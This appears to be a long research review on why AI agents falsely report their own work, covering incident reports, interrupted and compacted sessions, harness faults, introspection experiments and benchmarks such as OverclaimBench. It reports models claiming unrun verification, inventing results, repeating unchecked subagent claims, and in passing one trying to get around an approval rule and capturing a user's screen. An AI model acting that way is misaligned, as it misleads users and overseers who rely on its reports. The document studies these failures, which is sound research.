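- It claimed to have done or verified work when it hadn't 16 times.
- It invented details it had never observed 3 times.

Sixteen cases in 886 sessions is about 1.8%, if each came from a different session. The true rate may well be higher, because part of the screening was for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, and it could have missed milder overclaims.

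In one case, the model changed a revenue-reporting workflow and told the user that it had verified it "end-to-end". It had run four checks but never the workflow itself, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In another, it opened a session to investigate a possible security flaw, did nothing there, and reported the flaw as real. The session's log contained no events. In both cases, what the model had done was already enough to rule out its claim, so it didn't need a better record to avoid making it.

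A third case resembles the one in which a subagent checked only 100 rows. While investigating a faulty software release, Mythos 5 repeated a subagent's claim that the release had caused an alert. It didn't check the time of the alert, which had gone off three and a half minutes before the release. Its context contained both the wrong claim and a way to test it.

Even a session that Anthropic chose as typical contained an outdated claim. The model described a set of code changes as verified by that night's run, although it had changed the code after the run. A reader who checked only that the run had happened would have accepted the report.

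The article concludes that Mythos 5 often knew it was doing wrong and went ahead. The model's quoted reasoning supports this for two other incidents, one in which it tried to get around an approval rule and one in which it captured a user's screen during a meeting. For the false reports, the article quotes only what the model said afterwards. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 presents interpretability evidence that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive, but this evidence also covers only the actions themselves, not the model's reports of them.

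Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5. The published card includes a remark from that review that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The remark cites internal reports and preliminary measurements but gives no numbers. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to cover subagents in future assessments, but it didn't publish how often Opus 5 does this. The remark also doesn't show whether the subagents' claims were usually true.

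People who tried Opus 5 before its release also said it made confident claims, sometimes based on data it had invented, and then retracted them theatrically. The Mythos 5 review noted the same pattern and described it as understated in the draft.

The same document contains the evidence that comes closest to showing whether a model knows that what it says is false. Anthropic used summaries to inspect more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts. It found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. The second behavior looks more like lying than the first. But Anthropic doesn't count the two separately, and the answers were to training tasks, so they may not have been reports on the model's own work.

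Newer models may report their own work more honestly. Anthropic found that Opus 5 discloses bad or lazy behaviour substantially more readily, and that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Both results come from Anthropic's own tests, and neither is specifically about interrupted or background work.

Independent evidence on this point is scarce. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which focused on whether agents could start running without human knowledge. *Your AI agent reports 80% task completion. It fabricated it* (MVPBuilder_io, 2026) cites METR's finding that at least 16% of successful runs on eight-hour tasks involved cheating. Despite the article's title, this figure measures cheating, not false reports. An agent can cheat to pass a test and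 truthfully report that the test passed, or complete a task without cheating but claim to have read a file it skipped.

### Which false reports get noticed

Each of these sources counts a false report only after someone, or some program, has noticed it.

| Source | What has to happen before a false report counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Issues about Opus 4.8 | A user notices and files or joins a report | Individual cases, no rate |
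| Tamba | The person running the workflow compares the summary with the files | Four cases, no rate |
| Tang and colleagues | A developer objects in a session that later becomes public | 22.58% of 16,118 episodes |
| Mythos 5 screening | Claude flags the problem and staff keep it | 16 cases in 886 sessions |

The first three don't include false reports that nobody checks. This probably hides more errors in background work than in work a developer watches on screen. A user who is told that a button is fixed will click it and complain if it isn't, but may not find out for months that an agent never copied the 500 rows it claimed to have copied overnight.

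Issue trackers also leave out the cases in which a model described its work accurately. Suppose a tracker contains ten cases in which a model invented results after a cancelled batch. If there were 100 cancelled batches in that period, the model did this at least 10% of the time, but if there were 100,000, the rate could be as low as 0.01%. To show that cancellation causes the problem, one would also need to know how often the model invents results when nothing is cancelled.

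A visible cancellation also affects how people explain what went wrong. A user who scrolls up and finds the word "Cancelled" will probably blame the cancellation and mention it in the title of the bug report. If the same model invents a result in an uninterrupted session, the user is more likely to write that it lied. Issue trackers may therefore make the link between interruptions and false reports look stronger than it is.

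User complaints may underrepresent deliberate deception, because a model trying to hide something would have reason to avoid claims that are easy to check. The complaints would then contain mostly clumsy errors, even if more careful deception also occurred.

The people in these studies are also unusual. Tang and colleagues warn that their data over-represent early adopters and leave out private projects, and Anthropic's staff know more than most users about what Claude tends to get wrong. Someone who doesn't program might accept more false reports, or delegate simpler work that produces fewer.

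### Apologies and later explanations

When a user catches a false report, the agent often explains how it happened. After the fabricated security flaw, Mythos 5 wrote that the word "indeterminate" had been "doing dishonest work", because it implied that the model had observed something it hadn't. After the mistaken alert, it wrote that "my prose kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". Both explanations sound perceptive, and people quote them as if they were confessions.

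A model's explanation of its own error is weak evidence of what caused it. The model writes the explanation after the user has pointed out the mistake, with the correction in its context. It can compare the false claim with the log and describe the difference, as any reader could, without access to what produced the claim. If the provider has since removed the reasoning from that turn, the model has even less evidence than someone who saved it. The model can give a sensible reason that played no part in the error, as shoppers did when they cited softness to explain their choice among identical stockings.

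Whether an agent apologises may also depend more on its training than on what it did. When users challenged o3, it invented excuses, while Opus 5 tends to retract its claims dramatically. This difference is poor evidence that one model was lying and the other was honestly mistaken.

An agent can apologize convincingly for inventing things and then do it again. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, by therealjhuber, describes a session with unreliable tool output in which Claude invented events, confessed, and then put another invention in the handoff document for the next session. He thinks Claude filled gaps with whatever its context made most available. The inventions were mostly about security attacks and a broken channel, and the session's instructions discussed such attacks at length. He stresses that he can't see inside the model, but his explanation is at least based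 on what Claude invented rather than on Claude's account of its motives.

An apology is useful to the extent that the user can check what it says. Mythos 5 admitted that its "end-to-end" claim rested only on offline checks, and anyone with the log could confirm which checks it had run. But if the row-copying agent says "I'm sorry, I assumed the copy had finished", the user still has to read the tool result to learn whether the agent had any reason to assume that.

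## Experiments that change what the record says

Researchers running an experiment, unlike those observing a real session, can restore the same moment many times, change one tool result or summary, and compare what happens next. Most of these experiments score the finished task and ignore the agent's final message, so they are better evidence of how much agents rely on the record than of whether a better record makes their reports true.

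### A false result for a database write

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents partway through a task and saved both the history and the state of the world. They then edited one or the other and let a model, which they call the receiver, continue from that point.

One of their two main experiments uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python to operate simulated everyday applications that share a database. GPT-5.5 worked on each task until its first successful write to the database, when the task was still unfinished. The researchers either kept the tool result confirming this write or replaced it with an error stating that the operation had not taken effect and no data had changed. Independently, they either left the write in the database or restored the database to its state just before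 the write. With either version of the database, the receiver could therefore get a true or a false tool result.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from every combination in 65 task families, for 1,040 runs. The table gives the share of runs that completed the whole task.

| | Tool result shows success | Tool result shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write missing from the database | 28.46% | 45.38% |
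| Write present in the database | 48.85% | 38.46% |

A success result therefore helps when it is true and hurts when it is false. The interaction measures how much its effect depends on the database:

I = (48.85 − 38.46) − (28.46 − 45.38) = 10.39 + 16.92 = 27.31 percentage points.

If receivers had ignored the tool result and always checked the database, both differences would be about zero, and so would the statistic I. The 97.5% confidence interval for I runs from 14.23 to 41.54 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Averaged over the two databases, a success result lowers completion by only about 3 points, which hides the effect. The effect is clearer when true results are compared with false ones, since receivers completed about 47% of tasks when the result was true and 33% when it was false.

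When the result showed success but the write was missing, receivers sent the request again in 52.69% of runs, compared with 10.38% when the write was present. Many must have seen some sign of the problem, but the false result still did a lot of damage.

False failure results instead led to duplicate writes. In 40 of the task families, the write had added a row to the database. When Claude Sonnet 5 received a false failure result for this write, it added the row again in 51.25% of runs, compared with 3.75% when it received the true success result. Restarting the 500-row copy from the top risks the same duplication. However, the error message included an unusually definite statement that no data had changed. A result that left it unclear whether the write had succeeded might have caused fewer duplicates.

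Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models. The interaction was positive in six of the eight models at the 97.5% level and in seven at the 95% level. The one model that missed both levels was GPT-4o mini, a much older model, which resent the request in more than half of its runs regardless of the tool result or database.

The success result sometimes included useful details that the error lacked, such as the identifier of a sent email. Some of the effect may come from those missing details rather than from whether the result was true. The mismatch was also artificial, because all 72 successful writes in the original AppWorld runs had really taken effect. The experiment therefore can't show how often agents receive false results, only how such results affect them.

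The scores depend only on the final state of the database. A receiver that trusts a false success result, skips the write and tells the user that everything is done fails the task. So does one that notices the missing write, fails to repair it and admits this, but only the first has made a false report. The 17-point drop in task success therefore can't be converted into a rate of false reports. It does show that one wrong tool result can change an agent's later behaviour while the model and the world stay the same. The agent's account of its work is probably affected too, but nobody measured that here.

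### One correction, written two ways

The other main experiment changes only the history and keeps the world fixed. In AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 moments when an agent had entered a wrong value and gave the receiver one of four histories. They then scored the receiver on the next two or three squares that still needed a correct value, usually including the one with the mistake.

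| History given to the receiver | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original, with the mistake visible | 50.13% |
| The original plus a note with no useful content | 50.57% |
| The original plus a truthful note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.78% |
| A false history in which the agent had entered the correct value | 43.70% |

The truthful note raised the score by about 15 points over the empty note, while the false history lowered it by about 6 points from the original. Both the truthful note and the false history contain the correct value, so seeing it can't be enough to help the receiver. A harness that corrects an agent's past mistakes in the record without fixing their effects could therefore do worse than one that leaves the history unchanged.

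The false history lowered scores by 2.30 points on the square it misdescribed and by 4.13 points on the others. The most natural explanation for the first loss is that the receiver treats a square marked as correct as finished and never goes back to it. The researchers have no explanation for the second. Most continuations also used all 24 steps they were allowed, so some of the differences may reflect how receivers allocated those steps.

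The two edits also differ in their apparent author. The note arrives as a user message, while the false history changes the agent's own action, and some earlier models were better at catching an error when it appeared to be the user's. The experiment didn't include a false note or a truthful correction in the agent's own action, so it can't separate the effect of an edit's truth from the effect of its apparent author.

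Most of the note's benefit came from supplying the correct value. In a separate set of runs, a note containing only that value raised the score by 11.70 points over the original history, compared with 16.46 points for the full note. A warning that marked the entry as wrong but offered no replacement had no clear effect. A harness can seldom supply the correct value. For example, it usually has no record of how many rows a killed script copied, so the best it can do is give the agent instructions for finding out.

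The researchers varied both the tool result and the world on AgentCE-Bench, as they had on AppWorld. The interaction was only 3.90 points, and it was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5. The much larger effect on AppWorld may depend on the kind of task.

The study's one piece of evidence about agents' own claims comes from the 1,350 unedited runs that supplied the AgentCE-Bench moments. The agent declared itself done 1,074 times in those runs, and in 393 of those cases (37%) the grid still held a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as entered. The tool results were accurate, since the agent had entered those values, but they weren't evidence that the values were right. The agent could have checked that by looking them up.

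### Lost responses and partial writes

In the AppWorld experiment, the researchers made the record wrong on purpose. Ordinary software can do the same by accident. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* simulates four such faults:

- A request times out after the server has received it.
- A write succeeds, but a read straight afterwards doesn't show it yet.
- Only part of a write takes effect.
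- Another process has changed the data since the agent last looked.

A small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, carried out two short office tasks under these faults. One was to create a customer record, mark the customer as active and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. One version of the agent retried any failed call immediately. In the second version, the harness checked after an ambiguous failure whether the action had already taken effect, and retried only if it had not.

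At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell with checking from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison favors the checking version, because the prompt told the other agent to retry without checking. An agent given the same errors but not that instruction might have checked for itself.

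In a smaller test, a version that checked what had happened but never retried did about as well as the version that did both. They succeeded in about 80% and 72% of runs, compared with 58% for a version that retried without checking. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking.

The check has to test for the whole outcome, which here means all 500 rows being in the destination table. If it tested only whether the table contained any rows, a copy that stopped at row 312 would pass. A check can also run too early and miss a write that has succeeded but isn't visible yet, so the paper's design allows the result "unknown" as well as true and false. The harness handles "unknown" itself instead of passing it to the model. That keeps the history simple, but if the harness runs out of attempts and returns a plain failure, the model will again have a result more definite than the evidence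 supports.

The paper lists incorrect final reports among the harms of lost responses, but the experiment didn't score what the agents reported.

### Commands that change before they run

The command in the history can also differ from the one the program received, because the history records what the model wrote, and the harness and the shell may alter it before it reaches the program. On Windows, for example, PowerShell can strip the quotation marks from `console.log("test")`, so the program receives `console.log(test)`.

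In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 47,828 shell commands that developers' agents had run on Windows, using a method that shows what each program received without running it again. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands containing code, escape sequences or long text. One common fault merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong command ran with no reported error. On Linux, commands from Claude Code and Codex arrived unchanged.

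This affects how people explain failures as well as how agents report them. Of 426 commands that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, 306 had been valid until something altered them in transit. The error messages pointed to the agent's text, so an agent that reported "I made a syntax error" would have been blaming itself for the harness's fault. Human reviewers, who had evidence of what had arrived, attributed 56 of 102 failures to alteration in transit. A model that read only the transcripts attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent. Studies that use a model to infer causes from transcripts, as Tang and colleagues did with developers' complaints, may make the same mistake.

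To measure the effect on final reports, Yang and colleagues gave agents tasks containing text that certain shells alter. Agents claimed to have finished in 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%), though some of those runs failed for reasons unrelated to the harness. In a smaller, clearer test, thirteen models each tried three times to save some work with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with a false claim of success.

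The researchers' repair tool, Intact, sends a command by a route that the shell can't reinterpret, such as a file. If no route is safe, it refuses the command and returns a result explaining what did not run and why. They tested it on Linux with commands containing an exclamation mark, which an interactive Bash session can treat as a request to reuse an earlier command. Without Intact, one Qwen2.5 model ran into this problem in 14 runs, 4 of which ended in a false claim of success. Another Qwen2.5 model ran into it in 12 runs, 1 of which ended in a false claim. With Intact, there were no false claims.

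The fall from five false claims to none is weak evidence that a faulty harness causes false reports, because the numbers are tiny and the models are old. Bash also printed an error when it failed to find an earlier command, so the models had some sign that something had gone wrong. Most importantly, Intact made the commands work. An agent can falsely claim success only when it has failed, so the false claims may have disappeared because the failures did. To find out whether agents become more truthful about failures, researchers would have to leave the failures in place and correct only the record.

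Yang and colleagues came close to doing this. They showed the agent the command it had sent, the command the program had received, and where the command had changed. This didn't significantly change how many multi-step tasks two Qwen2.5 models solved. In a separate test, a general description of how the harness passed on commands reduced the number of tasks one model solved from 50 to 36. These older models apparently couldn't use the information to work around the fault. They might still have used it to describe the failure accurately, but the comparison counted only solved tasks.

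### What the next agent learns about interrupted work

When one agent takes over from another, the files show what the earlier agent left behind but may not show what it tried, tested or ruled out. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much this missing history hinders the next agent. They had a Qwen model work on 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This produced 181 interrupted states.

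A second agent then continued from the same files. It was given either no account of the earlier work, the full log, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed headings. The notes covered what had changed, what the tests had shown, what was uncertain and what still needed checking. Three models took over from every state under each of these four conditions, making 2,172 runs.

Any account of the earlier work reduced the median number of steps, counting both actions and tool results, by 20% to 59%. When one Qwen agent took over from another, the second needed 99 steps with only the files, 41 with the full log, and 53 to 55 with a summary or notes. The full log was the most useful, but it brought the opening prompt to a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the shorter accounts.

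The effect on task success was smaller. With the full log, success rose by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Summaries and notes clearly helped only Devstral. Given enough time, an agent can often work out the project's state from its files, so losing the history increases repeated work more than it increases failures.

A final report is different because some of what it describes left no trace in the files. The next agent can run the tests and truthfully report that they pass now, but it can't tell from the code alone that they failed twice before an edit, or that the earlier agent never ran them. In 61 of the 181 states, the task was already solved when the second agent took over. If that agent found everything working and wrote "I fixed the bug", its report would be false even though the bug was fixed. KC and Budathoki didn't examine this kind of claim.

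They told each new agent to treat the account as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on it, which probably reduced the harm from mistakes in the notes. Each interruption also fell between recorded events, so no agent inherited a command that had stopped partway through or was still running. An account of the earlier work would probably matter more in those cases, since the files might still be changing.

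### How compaction changes an action's status

A compaction summary can omit an action or change whether it appears to have happened. In Tamba's cases, summaries presented output from killed commands as confirmed results.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a summary turned a finished edit into a larger, unfinished one. A programming agent had removed a function from one file, as instructed, and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary recorded an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and when the agent carried it out, the code broke. In another session, an agent was checking three possible answers to a question and had partly verified the correct one. The summary kept only the other two, and the agent never returned to the correct answer.

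Omissions like this made up about 90% of the compaction failures in the study. They are harder to notice than false statements, which may contradict something the agent sees later.

In 29 of the 35 failed AppWorld runs in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, the agent followed a summary entry. Tool outputs contradicted 3 of those entries and did not support another 22. In one run, a friend of the user had asked for certain movie titles, but the summary contained the task "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". The agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

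Most of these errors concerned what the agent should do next. Of the 29 entries, 15 changed the meaning of the user's request and 5 added a result nobody had asked for. The 3 contradicted entries were wrong about the state of the world, and the remaining 6 either repeated one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete. The study therefore found some mistakes about completed work, but they were not the main cause of failure.

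Unsupported entries are common partly because harnesses prompt models to write them. Of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, 21 call for decisions or next steps, which a tool output would rarely contain. In the summaries the study examined, 67.7% of the open tasks lacked a source, compared with only 3.4% of the exact identifiers. An entry without a source may still be a sensible plan, but after compaction the agent can't tell whether an entry came from a tool or from the model that wrote the summary.

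The failures were also less varied than the total suggests, because the 35 runs came from only 10 task scenarios. If each combination of scenario and failure pattern counts once, 15 of 19 still followed a summary entry. This doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded without the entry.

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restored AppWorld to its state at 590 compaction points. From each point, they compared up to five of the agent's next actions with its recent history intact and with the new summary instead. After compaction, more of the agent's actions failed, and it repeated more calls it had already made. The difference in failures was largest on the first action, with about 11 more per 100.

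In the test most relevant to self-reports, the researchers returned to the point where a run had originally ended and asked the model for its next action ten times with each type of context. When the context limit was 2,000 tokens, the model chose to finish in 44.6% of samples with the summary, compared with 66.6% with the full history. It did best, at 77.2%, when the harness kept only the most recent part of the history. With a summary, the model was more likely to keep working or add an answer the task didn't require.

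Here compaction made agents less likely to recognise that they had finished, which leads to repeated work and unnecessary changes. So it doesn't always push agents towards claiming too much. A limit of 2,000 tokens is extremely small, but the gap was also present at 4,000 and 8,000.

### Checking summaries against the source

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* also tests a repair. After each compaction, a separate model checks whether each entry in the new summary contains information from a tool output or the previous summary, and the harness deletes the entries that don't. Across two benchmarks and two agent models, this increased reliability, measured as the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts, by 2.1% to 8.9%. Because the repair can only delete entries, it can't restore anything the summary left out.

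It would also probably miss the error in Tamba's cases. "300 rows copied" has a valid source, since the script printed it, but the summary omits that something killed the script afterwards. To catch this, the check would have to test whether the tool output supports the status that the entry gives the action, including whether the command finished.

Chen and colleagues let the agent continue with its full history for a few more steps while one model writes the summary. Another model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans the agent relied on in those steps, and the harness repairs the summary if it doesn't. This check can catch omissions, which a check of the summary's existing entries can't. The method improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points on programming and web-research tasks.

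The method works because compaction errors usually show up quickly. In the programming tasks, 88% of first errors appeared within three steps. But a fact that matters only for the final report may not be needed that soon. If a test run stops early and the agent moves on to another file, its next three steps may not depend on that run. The summary could omit that the run stopped early and still pass, and the agent might write its final message hours later without that information.

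Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much less benefit from changing how compaction works. They compared five methods in the OpenCode harness, on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. By default, the agent summarised its own work. The alternatives were to clear old tool outputs as well, save the full history to a file, remove earlier reasoning before summarising, or have a smaller model write the summary. None consistently beat the default.

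Saving the full history is the most surprising failure, because the agent could have looked up anything the summary left out. It made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on the research papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A complete log helps only if the agent opens it at the right time, and an agent that has forgotten a failed command has no reason to check the log for it.

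These results don't contradict the gains from checking summaries, since Salle and colleagues didn't test any method that checks them. They triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens or more, while the AppWorld agents in the pruning study peaked at about 13,000 tokens even without compaction. Their comparison was also small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, so it could have missed modest improvements.

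Their explanation is that benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is, because the goal stays the same and the agent's progress is in its files, so it can recover most of what it forgets. Information that exists only in the conversation is easier to lose. The instructions for the program-rebuilding tasks included three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

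The same thing happened in 44 real programming sessions, where summaries omitted 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions on how to work and 36.8% of their limits on what to touch. The status of an action is often just as easy to lose, because the project's files may not show that the user cancelled a deployment or that the last test run came before the last edit. It therefore makes sense for Codex to keep its interruption marker outside the summary.

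### Words the model did not write

A harness can also change the record by adding text the model didn't write and attributing it to the model. A model that could recognise its own words might notice such changes.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested this in 2025. The researchers showed a Claude model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word. They then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually replied that the word was an accident.

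The model might have reached that answer just by reading the conversation and seeing that the word didn't fit. To test this, the researchers added a pattern associated with the random word to the model's internal activations while it processed the original sentence. The visible text stayed the same, but the model now often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for having said it. Adding an unrelated concept, or adding the right one after the forced word, didn't have this effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models.

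The model therefore judged authorship by more than the text, and it seems to have used a trace in its activations of what it had been about to say. This trace is a limited memory, because in an ordinary session the model computes those activations from the text in its context. If a harness inserts an action that the model would plausibly have taken, the activations will be the same as if the model had written it. So, as argued earlier, two histories with the same context still lead to the same reports, unless someone alters the activations directly.

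G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, later found a similar effect in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. For example, they asked it to think of a food, forced its answer to begin with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone had written that opening for it. In five topics where the model reliably detected this, they replaced its stored representation of the original request with one from a request to describe haggis, or the equivalent for that topic. The model's estimated probability that someone had written the opening fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. In a reverse test on eight topics, they made the model disown a freely chosen answer in every topic.

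This is useful support from another model family, but it isn't fully independent because Lindsey works at Anthropic. The prompts were also short and simple. The paper notes that an agent's context mixes the model's own words with large amounts of tool output, and that nobody knows how well this ability works in such a context.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations in the earlier part of a conversation, then asked whether it could detect them. It almost always answered no, with a detection rate of 0.3%, but the rate rose to 39.9% after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms increased by only 0.6%. The model's activations contained signs of detection even when it answered no, so a denial can be poor evidence that a model has no relevant information. The study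 didn't test whether the model could recognise its own words.

Tests that change only the text are closer to what a harness does. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted statements into a model's side of the conversation that contradicted preferences it had consistently expressed. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these, depending on the method, with no false alarms. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), reported that the ability varied between models, was shallow, and rarely showed unless someone asked.

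Inserted statements that contradict a model's known preferences should be among the easier ones to catch. But a false record that the agent ran the tests, or that its database write succeeded, is what the agent would expect to find in its history. If it repeats that record in its final report, it will probably have no internal sign that the record is false.

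## Experiments in which the agent had a complete record

Agents sometimes make false reports even when their records are complete and accurate, which suggests that poor records are not the only cause. Several studies compared agents' final messages with what their tools had returned. All of them found false claims, though some models made far fewer than others.

### File reviews with nothing broken

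*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* uses OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. No tools are broken and no files are missing. Two tasks involve text. In one, the agent plans a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents, and in the other it vets 240 mathematical proofs. The other three involve code: a security audit of 100 files, a review of 100 infrastructure files, and a decision on whether to release a payments service of 221 files. Every folder fits in the context window of all eight proprietary models in the study. The largest folder fills 76% of the smallest window, and the others fill at most 27%.

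The study also includes four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each of the twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The proprietary models ran in their developers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

A program measured coverage from the tool results. It found the lines that appear in only one file, and counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines had reached the agent or one of its subagents. This measure is generous, since seeing one line of a file is enough even if the file has several hundred. When a run left files untouched, a judge model compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of those files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or explicitly claimed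 a complete review. The prompt had asked agents to describe the scope of their review, so an agent that did not mention a gap left out something the user had requested.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of these (52.8%), didn't mention the gap in 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in 152 (19.6%). The study calls the first two groups misleading, a combined 80.4%. The explicit claims are clearer evidence of false self-reports, since an omission is not a false statement.

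| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
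| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |

The ranking of models depends heavily on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims but usually didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or denied it.

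Some of the false claims are blatant. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported that it had read all 240 "in full". Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. The omissions are subtler, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets" after opening 24 of the 519 documents in them. In a better report, Opus 5 counted the proofs it had read and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

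The judge labelled each incomplete run eight times and gave the same label every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were between an omission and an explicit claim, so the combined rate of 80.4% is a little more reliable than the split between the two. The rates probably don't apply to everyday work. The researchers developed the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, tangled folders because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

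### Missed defects

Each folder contained one to four planted defects, such as full payment-card numbers in a database or a disabled fraud alarm. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it touched every file.

Most of this difference probably comes from how much the agents had read. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim of completeness removes the reader's reason to look again, though it doesn't make the agent miss a defect. Agents that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. The share was high partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to spot.

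### What a single agent could have known

Some agents in the main experiment used subagents, which makes it harder to tell what they knew. Claude Opus 5, the three GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro never used them. These five models explicitly claimed a complete review in 164 of their 320 incomplete runs (51%). In 600 runs of a further experiment, the prompt forbade subagents. Of those runs, 342 were incomplete, and 207 of the incomplete runs (60.5%) ended with an explicit false claim.

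Everything these agents had read had passed through their own context, with no gaps from interrupted commands or lost results, so missing information can't explain these claims.

They could still be oversights, because the context contains no running total of files read. The agent has to compare hundreds of file names with tool calls scattered through a long history to notice a gap. An agent that has opened 175 of 221 files could lose count. It might also print a whole folder with one command and not notice that the harness cut the output short.

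Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If miscounting were the main cause, false claims should be more common when little was left unread. Miscounting also would not lead an agent that had opened one file out of 240 to claim it had read them all. The pattern fits an agent that writes "I read all the files" without consulting its history, which could be a habit from training of ending every review with a statement of full coverage. It also fits an agent that knows about the gap and hides it, and the study makes no claim about which explanation is right.

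One follow-up test supports inattention as the explanation in at least some cases. The researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs, the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form as if the proof had contained the standard argument, and claimed to have checked every line. The model had no unread files to hide, and it seems to have described the proof it expected instead of the one in its context. The paper presents these runs as examples and doesn't report how often this happened.

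### When subagents do the reading

The experiment with 600 runs in which subagents were forbidden also included 600 in which they were required. Both conditions used the same five tasks, with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. In the second condition, the prompt instructed each agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine the findings itself.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
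|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Explicit false claims, among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made the reviews much better. They also made misleading reports less likely overall, because fewer reviews had a gap to disclose. But when a gap remained, agents disclosed it less often. This drop was clear for the Claude models, while the GPT-5.6 models almost never disclosed gaps, with or without subagents. The two sets of incomplete reviews aren't quite comparable, since the gaps that remain when agents use subagents may be smaller and harder to notice.

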